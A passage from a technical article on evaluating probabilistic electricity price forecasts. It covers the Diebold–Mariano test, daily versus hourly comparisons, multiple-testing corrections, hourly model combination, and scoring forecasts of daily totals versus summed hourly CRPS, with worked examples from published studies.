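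The effect weakens as outcomes become more predictable. Lerch and colleagues found that when the predictable part is strong enough, the perfect forecast also scores best among the extreme cases. The distortion may be small for price spikes that forecasters can largely foresee, for example from a forecast of cold, windless weather, but an evaluator cannot count on this.

The remedy is to keep all the cases and use the weighted CRPS described earlier, with the weight on high values. The last column of the table includes only the part of the integral above 1.64, which 5% of outcomes exceed. The extremist forecast is again the worst, because on ordinary days it puts far too much probability above the threshold. The perfect and unconditional forecasts score almost the same, since knowing the predictable part helps only a little with such rare events.

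Sorting outcomes into groups causes the same problem, even if the evaluator includes every outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that splitting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation. In a table of scores for low-price, medium-price and high-price days, a calibrated forecast would appear too low on the high-price days and too high on the low-price days.

The distinction affects several common ways of dividing up the day:

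| Safe selection | Selection by outcome |
|---|---|
| Hours 18 to 21 of every day | The four most expensive hours of each day |
| Days with a low wind forecast | Days on which wind output turned out low |
| Hours when the model forecast a negative price | Hours when the price was negative |
| All days, including those with spikes | All days except those with extreme prices |

The last row shows the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma. Removing extreme days as outliers rewards models that give spikes no probability. The wind example is less obvious because the evaluator does not select by price. But low wind output tends to raise prices, and the forecaster did not know the wind output in advance, so this selection also favours forecasts that are too high.

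### Night hours in solar forecasts

Solar power output is zero at night, and sensible models forecast zero output, so their CRPS is zero in those hours. Suppose that on a day with 14 hours of daylight, one model's average score in daylight is 3.0 megawatts and another's is 3.3. Averaged over all 24 hours, the scores are 1.75 and 1.93. The order and the 9% relative gap are unchanged, but both scores look much better. How much the night hours lower the average depends on their number, so 24-hour averages from different seasons or latitudes are hard to compare.

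Including the night hours does not change the skill score computed from the summed scores, because those hours add zero to both the model's sum and the reference's. Skill scores and ratios for individual night hours are undefined because they require dividing zero by zero. In a count of hours won, every night hour is a tie.

A comparison can legitimately leave out the night, because anyone can calculate in advance when the sun will be below the horizon. It should not leave out every hour with zero measured output, because that would also remove daytime hours when snow covers the panels or a fault shuts down the plant, and forecasts can fail badly in those hours.

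Excluding night hours, even legitimately, can change the ranking if one model gives positive probability to output at night. Suppose model C scores 2.9 in each of the 14 daylight hours and 0.2 in each of the 10 night hours, while model D scores 3.0 and 0. C has the lower total over daylight hours, but D has the lower total over the whole day, 42.0 against 42.6. Someone who uses the forecasts without changing them should include the night. If the user can set all night forecasts to zero, C is the better model.

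## Comparing models hour by hour

A separate average score for each hour shows when in the day each model does well, but it uses far fewer cases than the daily total. A year of data gives 365 cases for hour 19 and 8,760 for all hours together. With so few cases, a model can lead in an hour by luck, so researchers usually test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

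The usual test comes from a 1995 paper by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. It needs only the loss differentials (model 1's score minus model 2's on the same cases), so it works for the CRPS, the absolute error and most other scores, whatever the models are. Suppose $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_T$ are the differentials on $T$ days and $\bar\Delta$ is their average. The test statistic is

$$\mathrm{DM}=\frac{\bar\Delta}{\sqrt{\hat V/T}},\qquad \hat V=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(1-\frac{k}{K+1}\Bigr)\hat\gamma_k.$$

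Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differentials, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differentials $k$ days apart. The sum allows for runs of good or bad days, which make an average less reliable. For example, if the correlation between differentials is 0.3 one day apart, 0.09 two days apart, and so on, ignoring the covariances makes the standard error 27% too small. Electricity researchers often set $K$ to 7 to cover a full week.

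If the two models are equally good and $T$ is large, DM is approximately standard normal. Suppose model 1's daily score is on average 6 euros higher than model 2's over 365 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 60 euros and are uncorrelated. The standard error of the mean difference is $60/\sqrt{365}=3.14$ euros, so DM is $6/3.14=1.91$. Equally good models would produce a value at least this high 2.8% of the time, and a value at least this far from zero in either direction 5.6% of the time.

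At the 5% level, the conclusion then depends on the null hypothesis. The test rejects the one-sided null that model 1 is at least as good as model 2 (p = 2.8%), but not the two-sided null that the models are equally good (p = 5.6%). Failing to reject either null does not show that the models are equally good, because the test period may be too short.

The survey *Forecasting* (2020) notes that the test makes very few assumptions. The main one is that the differentials have the same mean, variance and covariances throughout the test period.

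Price spikes affect the test less than one might expect, because the CRPS changes by at most one euro when the price changes by one euro. If two forecasts have the same shape but are centred on 85 and 90 euros, their scores so never differ by more than 5 euros, even when the price is 1,000. Large score differentials arise when the forecasts are far apart. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) develops tests for series in which such extreme values are common.

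### One daily test or 24 hourly tests

For 24 hourly prices, the loss differentials on day $d$ are

$$\Delta_{d,h}=\mathrm{CRPS}^{(1)}_{d,h}-\mathrm{CRPS}^{(2)}_{d,h},\qquad \Delta_d=\sum_{h=1}^{24}\Delta_{d,h}.$$

A researcher can run one test on the daily sums or 24 tests, one for each hour. The one-sided null hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ \mathbb{E}[\Delta_d]\le 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_0^{h}:\ \mathbb{E}[\Delta_{d,h}]\le 0,\quad h=1,\dots,24.$$

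The daily null hypothesis is that model 1's expected summed score is no higher than model 2's. Each hourly null is the same hypothesis for the score in a single delivery hour. If all 24 hourly nulls are true, the daily null is also true, but the daily null can be true even when several hourly nulls are false.

Suppose model 1 is better by 1 euro in 12 hours and worse by 1 euro in the other 12. If each hour's differential has a standard deviation of 5 euros, the standard error of its mean over 365 days is 0.26 euros, and the hourly DM statistic is typically 3.8 in absolute value. The hourly tests would detect nearly all of these differences. The expected daily sum is zero, so collecting more data would not help the daily test distinguish the models.

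This can happen even when the gains and losses are unequal. In the earlier example, model A was better by 0.3 euros in each of 20 calm hours and model B by 1.8 euros in each of four peak hours. Suppose the differentials are independent across hours, with a standard deviation of 1 euro in calm hours and 12 in peak hours. The typical hourly DM is then 5.7 in A's favour in the calm hours and 2.9 in B's favour in the peak hours. For the daily sum it is only 0.9 in B's favour, because B's total advantage of 1.2 euros is small relative to the noise from the peak hours.

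The daily test is stronger when one model is slightly better all day. Suppose model 2 is better by the same amount $\mu$ in every hour, the differentials have the same standard deviation $s$, and any two hours have a correlation of $\rho$. The daily sum has a mean of $24\mu$ and a variance of $24s^2(1+23\rho)$, so its DM exceeds the hourly one by a factor of

$$\frac{24\mu}{s\sqrt{24(1+23\rho)}}\div\frac{\mu}{s}=\sqrt{\frac{24}{1+23\rho}}.$$

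With $\mu=0.3$ euros, $s=5$ euros and 365 days, the hourly DM statistic is typically 1.15, and an hourly test at the 10% level detects the gain 45% of the time.

| Correlation between hours | Factor | Typical DM of the daily sum | Chance that the daily test detects the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.6 | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 62% |
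| 1 | 1.0 | 1.15 | 45% |

With a correlation of 0.3, an hourly test needs about three times as many days to match the daily test. With a correlation of 1, the other 23 hours add no information.

The factor also shows the problem with pooling all the hourly differentials into one long series and treating them as independent. Koechlin, Bovera and Secchi (2026), in *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series*, test daily averages, at some loss of power, because errors within a day are strongly correlated. Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga (2026), in *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting*, instead report tests pooled over the 24 hours of Spanish prices. Their published standard errors match a calculation that treats about 26,300 hourly errors as independent. If they computed the tests in the same way and the differentials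 have a correlation of 0.3, the correct standard errors are 2.8 times as large. One of their p-values, 0.017 in favour of a flexible distribution over the normal, would then rise to about 0.4.

El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, base their daily tests on the absolute difference between the sum of the 24 forecast prices and the sum of the 24 actual prices, rather than on summed hourly scores. A forecast that is 10 euros too high in 12 hours and 10 euros too low in the other 12 has an error of zero by this measure, although its 24 absolute errors add up to 240 euros. Their tests therefore compare forecasts of the day's total price, while the error table beside them compares hourly forecasts.

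### False findings among 24 tests

If two models are equally good in every hour, each one-sided test at the 10% level still has a 10% chance of rejecting equal accuracy. Testing all 24 hours therefore produces 2.4 false findings on average. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%.

Correlation between hours does not change the expected number of false findings, but it makes them cluster. With perfect correlation and tests at the 10% level, all 24 hours would be falsely significant one time in ten, and none would be the other nine times. A block of six significant evening hours is therefore weaker evidence than six significant hours scattered over the day.

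The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 24 tests and an overall level of 10%, each hour needs a p-value below 0.42%, or a DM above 2.64 instead of 1.28. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 10%, however the tests are correlated. The correction also reduces power. In the example with a uniform gain of 0.3 euros, it lowers the average number of significant hours from about 11 to fewer than two.

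A less severe approach accounts for the correlation. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) propose simultaneous confidence bands for expected scores and skill scores in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*. If the 24 hours were independent, ordinary 90% intervals would all contain their true values only 8% of the time. A simultaneous 90% band is wide enough to contain all 24 true values 90% of the time.

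Many electricity researchers do not correct for multiple tests. Lebedev, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models*, compare ten models of German prices in pairs at the 5% level and explicitly decide against a correction. Ten models make 45 pairs, so we would expect about two false findings if all the models were equal. A correction would probably not change their main result, because the three linear models have CRPS values of 4.66 to 4.67 and the best neural network in the tests has 5.90, both on the half scale. El Mahtout and Ziel also leave out the correction, saying that it is not common practice in the field.

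Another approach is to decide beforehand which claim to test. Economists face the same problem when they compare forecasts for several horizons, such as one to eight quarters ahead. Rogier Quaedvlieg (2021) distinguishes a model that is better on average over the horizons from one that is better at every horizon. The first claim needs only a single test of the loss differences averaged over horizons. With hours in place of horizons, this is the daily test. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) tests the first claim by averaging the loss differences over eight horizons.

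The second claim, that the model is better in every hour, depends on its worst hour. A simple approach is to require all 24 one-sided tests to be significant at the ordinary level. This needs no correction, because if the claim is false, the model fails to be better in at least one hour, and the test for that hour would have to give a false positive. But it needs a lot of data. If the typical DM is 3 in every hour and the hours are independent, the chance that all 24 tests succeed at the 5% level is 11%. Quaedvlieg's test also uses the smallest of the statistics, but it takes its critical value from simulated data that keep the correlations. *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* (2022) applies a version of Quaedvlieg's test to several models at once.

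### Two kinds of neural network on German prices

*Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (Hanus and Baruník, 2025) reports both daily and hourly tests of forecasts of German prices for 1,649 days, from 27 June 2019 to 31 December 2023. Its new model, DistrNN, consists of 24 neural networks, one for each hour of the day. Each network estimates the probability that the price will stay below each of 31 thresholds, which are quantiles of past prices for that hour. Hanus and Baruník interpolate between these probabilities to get a CDF and read off 99 quantiles. DistrNN doesn't assume a particular family of distributions, so its forecasts can take almost any shape.

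The main competing model is the Johnson's SU network of Marcjasz and colleagues. Two linear models start from the same price regression, fitted to four different lengths of past data. LEAR-QRM averages the four forecasts and uses quantile regression on the previous 182 days to turn the average into a distribution, while LEAR-QRA puts all four into the quantile regression separately. Two naive models use the price from the previous day or week. For each kind of network, Hanus and Baruník report the best of four training runs and the average of all four. They also average the best runs of the two kinds to get the mixed network in the table.

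The scores are half-scale CRPS values in euros per megawatt-hour. The last column weights each period by its number of days.

| Model | Mid-2019 to 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | All days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, with past errors | 3.647 | 10.457 | 23.869 | 10.569 | 11.16 |
| Naive, with normal errors | 3.550 | 9.494 | 25.346 | 12.078 | 11.58 |
| LEAR-QRA | 1.649 | 4.933 | 12.035 | 5.359 | 5.50 |
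| LEAR-QRM | 1.352 | 4.189 | 10.651 | 4.422 | 4.72 |
| Johnson's SU, best run | 1.443 | 5.795 | 15.420 | 5.936 | 6.49 |
| DistrNN, best run | 1.424 | 5.800 | 14.385 | 5.563 | 6.18 |
| Johnson's SU, four runs | 1.329 | 5.691 | 13.521 | 5.260 | 5.86 |
| DistrNN, four runs | 1.374 | 5.551 | 13.475 | 5.240 | 5.83 |
| Mixed network | 1.320 | 4.776 | 13.100 | 5.200 | 5.55 |

In the daily tests, the best DistrNN run appears significantly better than the best Johnson's SU run, but the two four-run averages do not differ significantly. The mixed network is significantly better than both averages.

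Hanus and Baruník then compare the two best runs hour by hour. DistrNN is significantly better at the 10% level in about half of the hours, and the p-value is just above 10% in three more. In a few hours the p-value is near or above 90%, which means that the Johnson's SU network did better there.

About twelve hours are significant, far more than the 2.4 expected by chance. The few hours with p-values near 90% are weaker evidence, because equally good models would also produce about 2.4 p-values above 90%. DistrNN may be better in more than half of the hours. In the example of a uniform gain, the hourly tests detected the gain 45% of the time, so a model that is better by the same amount in every hour can appear better in only about half of them.

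To show that a gain differs between two hours, a researcher has to test the difference between the gains. Suppose the average gain is 0.50 euros in one hour and 0.30 in another, each with a standard error of 0.25. The DM values are 2.0 and 1.2, so only the first gain is significant at the 10% level. But the difference of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.35 if the hours are independent, so the true gains could easily be equal.

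Hanus and Baruník also compute the pinball loss for the tails alone, at the levels from 1% to 10% and from 90% to 99%, and compare the mixed network with the linear models. The network beats LEAR-QRA in most hours, even at peak times. LEAR-QRM beats the network in most hours, but the difference at midday is not significant. Averaged over all hours, LEAR-QRM's tail loss was 7% lower than the network's in 2021, 17% lower in 2022 and 12% lower in 2023. The network led only in the first period, when its loss was 12% lower than LEAR-QRM's.

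### The same effect across years

Volatile years dominate a pooled score, just as volatile hours dominate a daily score. In this study, 2022 makes up 22% of the days but half of LEAR-QRM's total score, while the period from mid-2019 to 2020 makes up 34% of the days but less than 10% of the score.

LEAR-QRM has the best score over all days, 4.72, but it comes third in the first period, behind the mixed network and the four-run Johnson's SU average. The mixed network beats it by only 0.03 euros in that period, and LEAR-QRM beats the mixed network by 0.59, 2.45 and 0.78 euros in the three later ones. Hanus and Baruník attribute this to the price shock from the war in Ukraine. They argue that networks trained on long histories adapt too slowly when the distribution of prices shifts suddenly, but are more accurate than linear models when it is fairly stable.

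Two other results make this explanation less certain. First, changing the software used to estimate LEAR-QRM changed its score by about ten times the gap between LEAR-QRM and the mixed network. For the first period, Hanus and Baruník got a score of 1.662 when they estimated LEAR-QRM the way Marcjasz and colleagues did, and 1.352 with newer software. Second, El Mahtout and Ziel found the opposite order in a similar comparison of German point forecasts. During the energy crisis from September 2021 to January 2023, the standard linear model had an average absolute error of 32.5 euros and the standard neural network 29.8. In the following year the linear model was slightly better, with 17.0 against 17.7.

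Such shifts also cast doubt on the test's assumption that the differentials have a constant mean. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) warns that tests of average performance over a whole sample can miss periods in which one model leads. It describes a test by Giacomini and Rossi (2010) that compares two forecasts locally, month by month. It also proposes a test that searches all possible start dates, end dates and forecast horizons at once and corrects for the size of the search. The null hypothesis is that model 1 is never worse than model 2, so a rejection supports the claim that model 2 was better for some period and horizon.

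For electricity prices, a simpler first step is to score each year or season separately. A researcher should set the periods from the calendar or from information available before the auction, because choosing them after seeing the score differentials would risk false findings, just as running 24 uncorrected tests does.

### Which hours differ in other studies

Ciarreta and colleagues report errors for every hour in their Spanish study. They forecast prices for 2022 to 2024 with a separate model for each hour and compare three families of distributions: the normal, Johnson's SU and the sinh-arcsinh, which can be skewed and have heavy or light tails. In one version of Johnson's SU, the two shape parameters stay constant, while in another all four parameters depend on demand, wind, solar power and other variables.

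The sinh-arcsinh model has the lowest average absolute error over the day, at 19.34 euros, but it is best in only ten of the 24 hours, mostly at night and around midday. The normal model is best in eight hours, including all those from 7 to 11, and versions of Johnson's SU are best in the other six, mainly in the evening. Many of the differences are tiny. Apart from one failed forecast, all the models are within 0.4 euros of each other in each of the first six hours, so it matters little which model is best in those hours.

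The differences are larger in the upper tail. At the 99% quantile, the average pinball loss is 1.55 for the normal model and 1.29 for Johnson's SU with four varying parameters. All of this gain comes from four evening hours.

| Pinball loss at the 99% quantile | Normal | Johnson's SU, four varying parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 20 to 23 | 3.46 | 1.77 |
| The other 20 hours | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| All hours | 1.55 | 1.29 |

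The shape of evening prices probably explains this. In 2022, hour 20 had the strongest skewness and the heaviest tails of any hour, and a symmetric normal distribution cannot describe occasional large spikes. For someone who mainly buys at night or around midday, the more flexible model offers hardly any advantage at this quantile.

The hourly figures also show that one model's poor daily average comes from a single hour. Johnson's SU with constant shape parameters has an average absolute error of 21.89 euros over the whole day, compared with 19.44 for the normal model. In hour 3, however, its error is 71.04 euros, with a standard error of 58.23, while the other four models have errors of 12.56 to 12.83. A standard error about as large as the excess is typical of a single very large miss. An excess of about 58 euros averaged over 1,096 days corresponds to one forecast that was wrong by roughly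 64,000 euros, in a market where the highest price was 700. The losses at the four quantiles also suggest a miss of this size, with the forecast far too high. Without hour 3, the model's average is 19.75, almost equal to the normal model's 19.73.

This failure also affects the test, because one huge miss raises the variance of the differentials so much that even a large difference is not significant. The model's error is 3.4 euros lower than the naive forecast's, but the p-value is 0.162. The likely problem was one unstable estimate, which a simple limit on forecast prices would have caught, but the daily average and the test alone would lead a reader to conclude that the distribution was unsuitable.

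El Mahtout and Ziel compared models of German prices by the square root of the average squared error for each hour of the day over a two-year test. The standard linear model was best in the first hour, and a network that combines linear and nonlinear parts was best in the other 23. All the models did well in the first and last hours and worse at peak times. The linear model's success in the first hour is plausible because the last price of the previous day strongly influences early prices, and a linear model can use that relationship directly.

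El Mahtout and Ziel nevertheless report only daily tests. They argue that hourly tests might favour different models at different hours, which would make it infeasible to choose a single best one. That is a good reason to run a daily test when a company will use only one model, but not to leave out the hourly tests, because a company can use different models at different hours.

Koechlin and colleagues found the clearest effect of the time of day. Most models forecast the price directly, but theirs forecast the auction's supply and demand curves and calculate the price where they cross. In 2024 these models were competitive with the best price models in Italy and France and reduced the absolute error in midday hours by up to 27%. Midday prices often drop sharply, and the curves contain information about how far prices can fall. In Germany the price models kept a clear and significant advantage,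 so a finding about midday hours in one market may not apply to another.

### Combining models with hourly weights

A forecaster can combine models that are better at different hours. In the example of models A and B, using A in the calm hours and B in the peak hours gives a summed score of 44.8, which is 12% lower than B's 50.8.

Choosing the better model for each hour from the test results would overstate this gain. Suppose two models are equally good in every hour, and the difference between their scores in each hour has the earlier standard error of 0.26 euros. Picking the model that happened to score better in each hour would make the combination look about 0.10 euros better per hour than either model, or 2.5 euros better over the day. This apparent gain would not carry over to new days, so the choice has to be based on data from before the test period.

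Weighted averages are safer than outright choices, because the CRPS rewards averaging. If a forecaster gives weight $w$ to the CDF $F$ and the rest to $G$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(wF+(1-w)G,\,y)=w\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)+(1-w)\,\mathrm{CRPS}(G,y)-w(1-w)\int(F-G)^2dx.$$

The last term is never negative, so the combination always scores at least as well as the weighted average of the two scores. It gains most when the forecasts disagree. Averaging quantiles instead of probabilities also never scores worse than the average score. In Hanus and Baruník's results for 2021, the best runs of the two networks scored 5.795 and 5.800, and their average scored 4.776, 18% lower.

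Jonathan Berrisch and Florian Ziel developed CRPS learning, a way to learn the weights from past scores. The method builds on the quantile form of the CRPS, so the weights can differ between quantile levels. One model may get most of the weight at the centre of the distribution and another in the upper tail. In *Multivariate probabilistic CRPS learning with an application to day-ahead electricity prices* (2023), they let the weights vary by hour as well.

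An algorithm called Bernstein online aggregation updates the weights every day. El Mahtout and Ziel use it for point forecasts, where the steps are easier to follow. All models start with equal weights in each hour. After the auction, the algorithm checks whether the combined forecast was too high or too low and how far each model's forecast was from the combined one. If the combined forecast was too high, a model that was 4 euros lower gets a credit of 4, because it would have pulled the combination in the right direction, and a model that was 4 euros higher gets a debit of 4. Credits raise a model's weight in that hour for the next day and debits lower it, with smaller adjustments for models whose credits and debits vary a lot. A model that is mediocre on its own can therefore get a large weight if it tends to correct the errors of the others.

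With 24 hours and 99 quantile levels, a forecaster has 2,376 sets of weights to learn. Each set is learned from only one price per day, so it is much noisier than a single set for the whole day. Berrisch and Ziel therefore smooth the weights across neighbouring hours and levels. Strong smoothing gives nearly the same weights all day, while weak smoothing bases each hour's weights mostly on that hour's own history. The method chooses how much to smooth based on past performance.

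Berrisch and Ziel applied the method to German price forecasts from the study by Marcjasz and colleagues and obtained a significantly better CRPS than with equal weights. Hanus and Baruník acknowledge that the method improved on the original results and note that it would also work on their own forecasts.

El Mahtout and Ziel report that combinations with hourly weights reduced the absolute error in Germany by 4–11% compared with the individual models. Equal weights would also have provided part of that reduction, because it includes the benefit of averaging. To measure what the hourly weights add, a researcher would have to compare them with equal weights and with a single set of weights learned for the whole day.

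## Scoring a forecast of the daily total

The summed score is one way to get a single CRPS figure for each day. The other is to forecast the day's total and score that forecast once. If $T_d=\sum_{h=1}^{24}p_{d,h}$ is the total of the day's prices and $F^{T}_d$ is the forecast CDF for it, the score of the daily total is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F^{T}_d,\,T_d).$$

Either figure might appear in a table as "the daily CRPS". The summed score depends only on the 24 separate hourly distributions, while the score of the total also depends on how the hourly values vary together.

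The total is the natural target for quantities that accumulate, such as water flowing into a reservoir or a household's electricity consumption. For prices, the total divided by 24 is the day's average price, which is what someone who buys the same volume every hour pays per megawatt-hour. Dividing the forecast and the outcome by 24 also divides the CRPS by 24, so models rank the same whether we score the average price or the total.

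### What the hourly forecasts leave out

Suppose a forecast gives the price in each of two hours an equal chance of being 50 or 110 euros. If the two prices always move together, their total is 100 or 220. If they always move in opposite directions, it is 160 every day. If they are independent, it is 100, 160 or 220, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The hourly forecasts are the same in all three cases. They determine the average total, 160 euros, but not its distribution.

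*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many joint distributions share the same distribution at every time step but imply different results for the whole period. It also reports that two-thirds of the recent general-purpose forecasting models surveyed produce only point forecasts or a separate distribution for each step. The scores of those models at each step can be added up, but scoring their forecast of the total requires an added assumption about how the steps depend on each other.

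Scoring the total is easy if each ensemble member is a complete day of 24 prices. The evaluator adds up the 24 prices of each member and computes the CRPS of the resulting ensemble of totals.

A forecaster who has only the 24 hourly distributions can use a copula, which describes how quantities depend on each other separately from their individual distributions, to build ensemble members that each cover the whole day. With a Gaussian copula, the forecaster draws 24 correlated normal numbers, converts each into a probability level, and reads off that hour's quantile at that level. The hourly distributions stay the same, and the correlations determine which levels occur together. The Schaake shuffle, a method from weather forecasting, instead reorders each hour's sampled values so that their ranks follow the pattern of past days.

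### An example with 24 hours

Suppose each of the 24 hourly forecast errors is normal with a standard deviation of 10 euros, and the errors in any two hours have a correlation of 0.5. Correct hourly forecasts have an expected score of 5.64 each, so the expected sum is 135.4.

If the correlation between any two hours is $\rho$, the total has variance $24\cdot 10^2\,(1+23\rho)$. With $\rho=0.5$, the variance is 30,000 and the standard deviation is 173 euros. The table shows five forecasts with the same correct hourly distributions but different assumed correlations. The scores follow from the formula for a normal forecast with the wrong spread.

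| Assumed correlation | Forecast standard deviation of the total | Expected score of the total | Days inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent hours) | 49 | 116.0 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 127 | 99.7 | 77% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 173 | 97.7 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 209 | 98.7 | 95% |
| 1 (perfect correlation) | 240 | 100.7 | 98% |

All five forecasts have an expected summed score of 135.4. Treating the hours as independent makes the score of the total 19% worse than using the true correlation, because the forecast is then much too narrow. Assuming perfect correlation makes it only 3% worse, because the forecast's spread is then 1.4 times the true spread. A rough guess at the correlation is much better than ignoring it. Assuming 0.25 when the true value is 0.5 makes the score 2% worse, although the 90% interval for the total then contains only 77% of outcomes.

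Adding up the 24 hourly 90% quantiles gives the 90% quantile of the total only if the hours are perfectly correlated. In this example, the sum is 308 euros above the centre, while the true quantile is 222 euros above it.

### Comparing the two scores

With the correct joint forecast, the expected score of the total cannot exceed the expected summed score. The expected CRPS of a correct forecast is half the average distance between two independent draws from it. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws of a whole day. Then

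$$\Bigl|\sum_h X_h-\sum_h X'_h\Bigr|\;\le\;\sum_h |X_h-X'_h|,$$

because hourly differences with opposite signs cancel on the left but not on the right. Averaging both sides and halving them gives the result.

In the normal example, the ratio of the total's score to the summed hourly score is $\sqrt{(1+23\rho)/24}$. It is 0.20 for independent hours, 0.72 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1 for perfect correlation. The total may therefore have a low score relative to the summed score only because hourly errors tend to cancel.

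The limit holds for expected scores but can fail on a single day. Suppose the outcomes of two hours are independent and standard normal, and the forecast is correct. If both outcomes are 3, the hourly scores add up to 4.87, while the score of the total is 5.20.

If the forecast has the wrong dependence between hours, the score of the total can also be worse than the summed score on average. Suppose two standard normal hours are always equal, but the forecast treats them as exact opposites. The forecast total is then always zero, while the true total has a standard deviation of 2. The expected score is 1.60 for the total, and the expected summed score is 1.13. If the average score of the total exceeds the average summed score over a long test period, something in the joint forecast must be wrong. A lower score for the total does not show that the joint forecast is right, because the forecast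 with independent hours scored 116.0 for the total, well below the summed score of 135.4.

### Two river forecasts with the same daily scores

ECMWF's December 2025 memorandum gives the example of an artificial ten-day forecast of a river's flow, in which all 11 members predict a flood peak of similar volume but on different days.

The memorandum compares this ensemble with one built from the daily quantiles. Each day's 11 flows are sorted from lowest to highest, and each new member keeps the same rank for all ten days. The bottom member has the lowest flow every day, and the top member has the highest, as if the peak lasted for most of the period. Forecasters who receive only daily quantiles often read them this way.

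Both ensembles contain the same 11 values on each day, so their daily CRPS values are identical. The scores for summaries of the whole period are very different:

| CRPS of | Original members | Members built from daily quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Total flow over ten days (m³/s) | 127 | 438 |
| Average flow (m³/s) | 12.7 | 43.8 |
| Variance of the flow within the period | 8.2 | 31.5 |

Keeping the same ranks every day amounts to assuming perfect correlation, which makes the forecast total as spread out as the daily values allow. This made the score only 3% worse in the price example, because prices in different hours moved together. In the river example, a peak on one day makes a peak on another day less likely, so the true total varies little and the forecast is far too wide.

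The figures come from one artificial forecast with one outcome, so they show that such a gap is possible but not how large it usually is. One of the figures must be slightly wrong, because the score of the total cannot exceed the sum of the daily scores when members have the same rank every day. ECMWF puts the daily scores between 15 and 45, so they cannot add up to much more than 420 over ten days.

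### A reversed ranking in wind power

*Probabilistic Forecasting of Temporal Trajectories of Regional Power Production* (2019) tests forecasts of German wind power for the next 72 hours on data from 2011 and 2012. One model estimates the dependence between the errors of different hours together with its other parameters, and another treats the errors as independent. The study also adds dependence to each model afterwards with a copula.

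| Model | Hourly CRPS, first day (MW) | 72-hour total (MWh) | 72-hour total with copula (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent errors | 676 | 34,868 | 34,758 |
| Independent errors | 564 | 37,712 | 30,465 |

The model with independent errors is 17% better on the hourly score but 8% worse on the total. After the copula adds dependence, it is 12% better on the total too. Without the copula, the choice of model therefore depends on whether the evaluator scores the hours or the total.

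Comparing the CRPS with the absolute error of the median helps to explain this. For a correct normal forecast, the CRPS is 0.71 times the absolute error. For the total, the ratio is 0.71 with dependent errors and 0.88 with independent errors. If the errors are roughly normal and unbiased, a ratio of 0.88 means the forecast spread is about a fifth of what it should be. With the copula, the independent-errors model's ratio falls to 0.70. That model already had the smaller absolute error for the total, so only its spread needed correcting.

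Assuming independent errors also tends to make the predicted maximum output over the 72 hours too high, because the forecast has 72 separate chances of a very high value. The CRPS for the maximum was 1,679 MW with independent errors and 935 MW with the copula.

### When the total hides the hours

A forecast of the daily total can score well even when the hourly forecasts are poor, because hourly errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum, as they do in El Mahtout and Ziel's daily tests.

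The same problem arises in machine learning research on forecasting many series at once, such as the traffic on hundreds of roads. A popular measure there is CRPS-Sum. At each time step, the evaluator adds up the forecast values of all the series in each member, adds up the outcomes, and computes the CRPS of the sum. This is like scoring the daily total, with series in place of hours. *Teger* (2026), a study of traffic forecasting, uses CRPS-Sum because the variance of a sum depends on the covariances, so a model that gets the dependence between series wrong also gets the spread of the sum wrong. The study also reports the average CRPS of the individual series.

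Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2022), in *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, tested what happens when forecasts are judged mainly on their sum. They compared a published model, GP-Copula, with two dummy models on the daily exchange rates of eight currencies. One dummy forecasts the average of the eight latest rates for every currency, and the other forecasts each currency's own latest rate. Both add a tiny random variation.

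| Model | CRPS-Sum | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Same average for every currency | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Each currency's latest rate | 0.0048 | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |

The first dummy forecasts the average of the eight latest exchange rates for every currency. This is a very poor forecast of the individual rates, and its CRPS is 48 times that of GP-Copula. But the eight forecasts add up to the sum of the latest rates, which is a good forecast of the next sum, so the dummy beats GP-Copula on CRPS-Sum.

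The second dummy beats GP-Copula on all three scores. Koochali and colleagues found this surprising because the dummy's forecasts look like random noise. The scores are not at fault, because exchange rates usually change little from one day to the next, which makes the latest rate a strong forecast. The result suggests that GP-Copula had not improved on that forecast. Koochali and colleagues recommend checking the CRPS of the individual series before CRPS-Sum, and point out that several papers did not report the individual scores.

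They also studied how much a wrong correlation in the forecast changes CRPS-Sum. With two standard normal series, it changed the score a lot when the true correlation was negative and hardly at all when it was positive. The formula for the wrong spread explains this difference. Suppose the two series are forecast as independent. If the true correlation is −0.8, the forecast spread of the sum is 2.2 times the true spread, and the expected score is 23% above the best possible. If the true correlation is +0.8, the forecast spread is three-quarters of the true spread, and the expected score is only 1.8% above the best possible.

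Koochali and colleagues regard this asymmetry as a flaw, since the true correlation is unknown in practice. Someone who needs only the sum might disagree, because a moderately wrong spread matters little to them. The effect also depends on the number of series. With 24 positively correlated hours, the errors in the pairwise correlations add up, so assuming independence worsened the score by 19% in the earlier example.

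In the extreme case, two series are exact opposites, so their sum is always zero. Any forecast that treats them as exact opposites then gets a perfect CRPS-Sum, whether it predicts that they vary by 1 or by 1,000.

### The energy score

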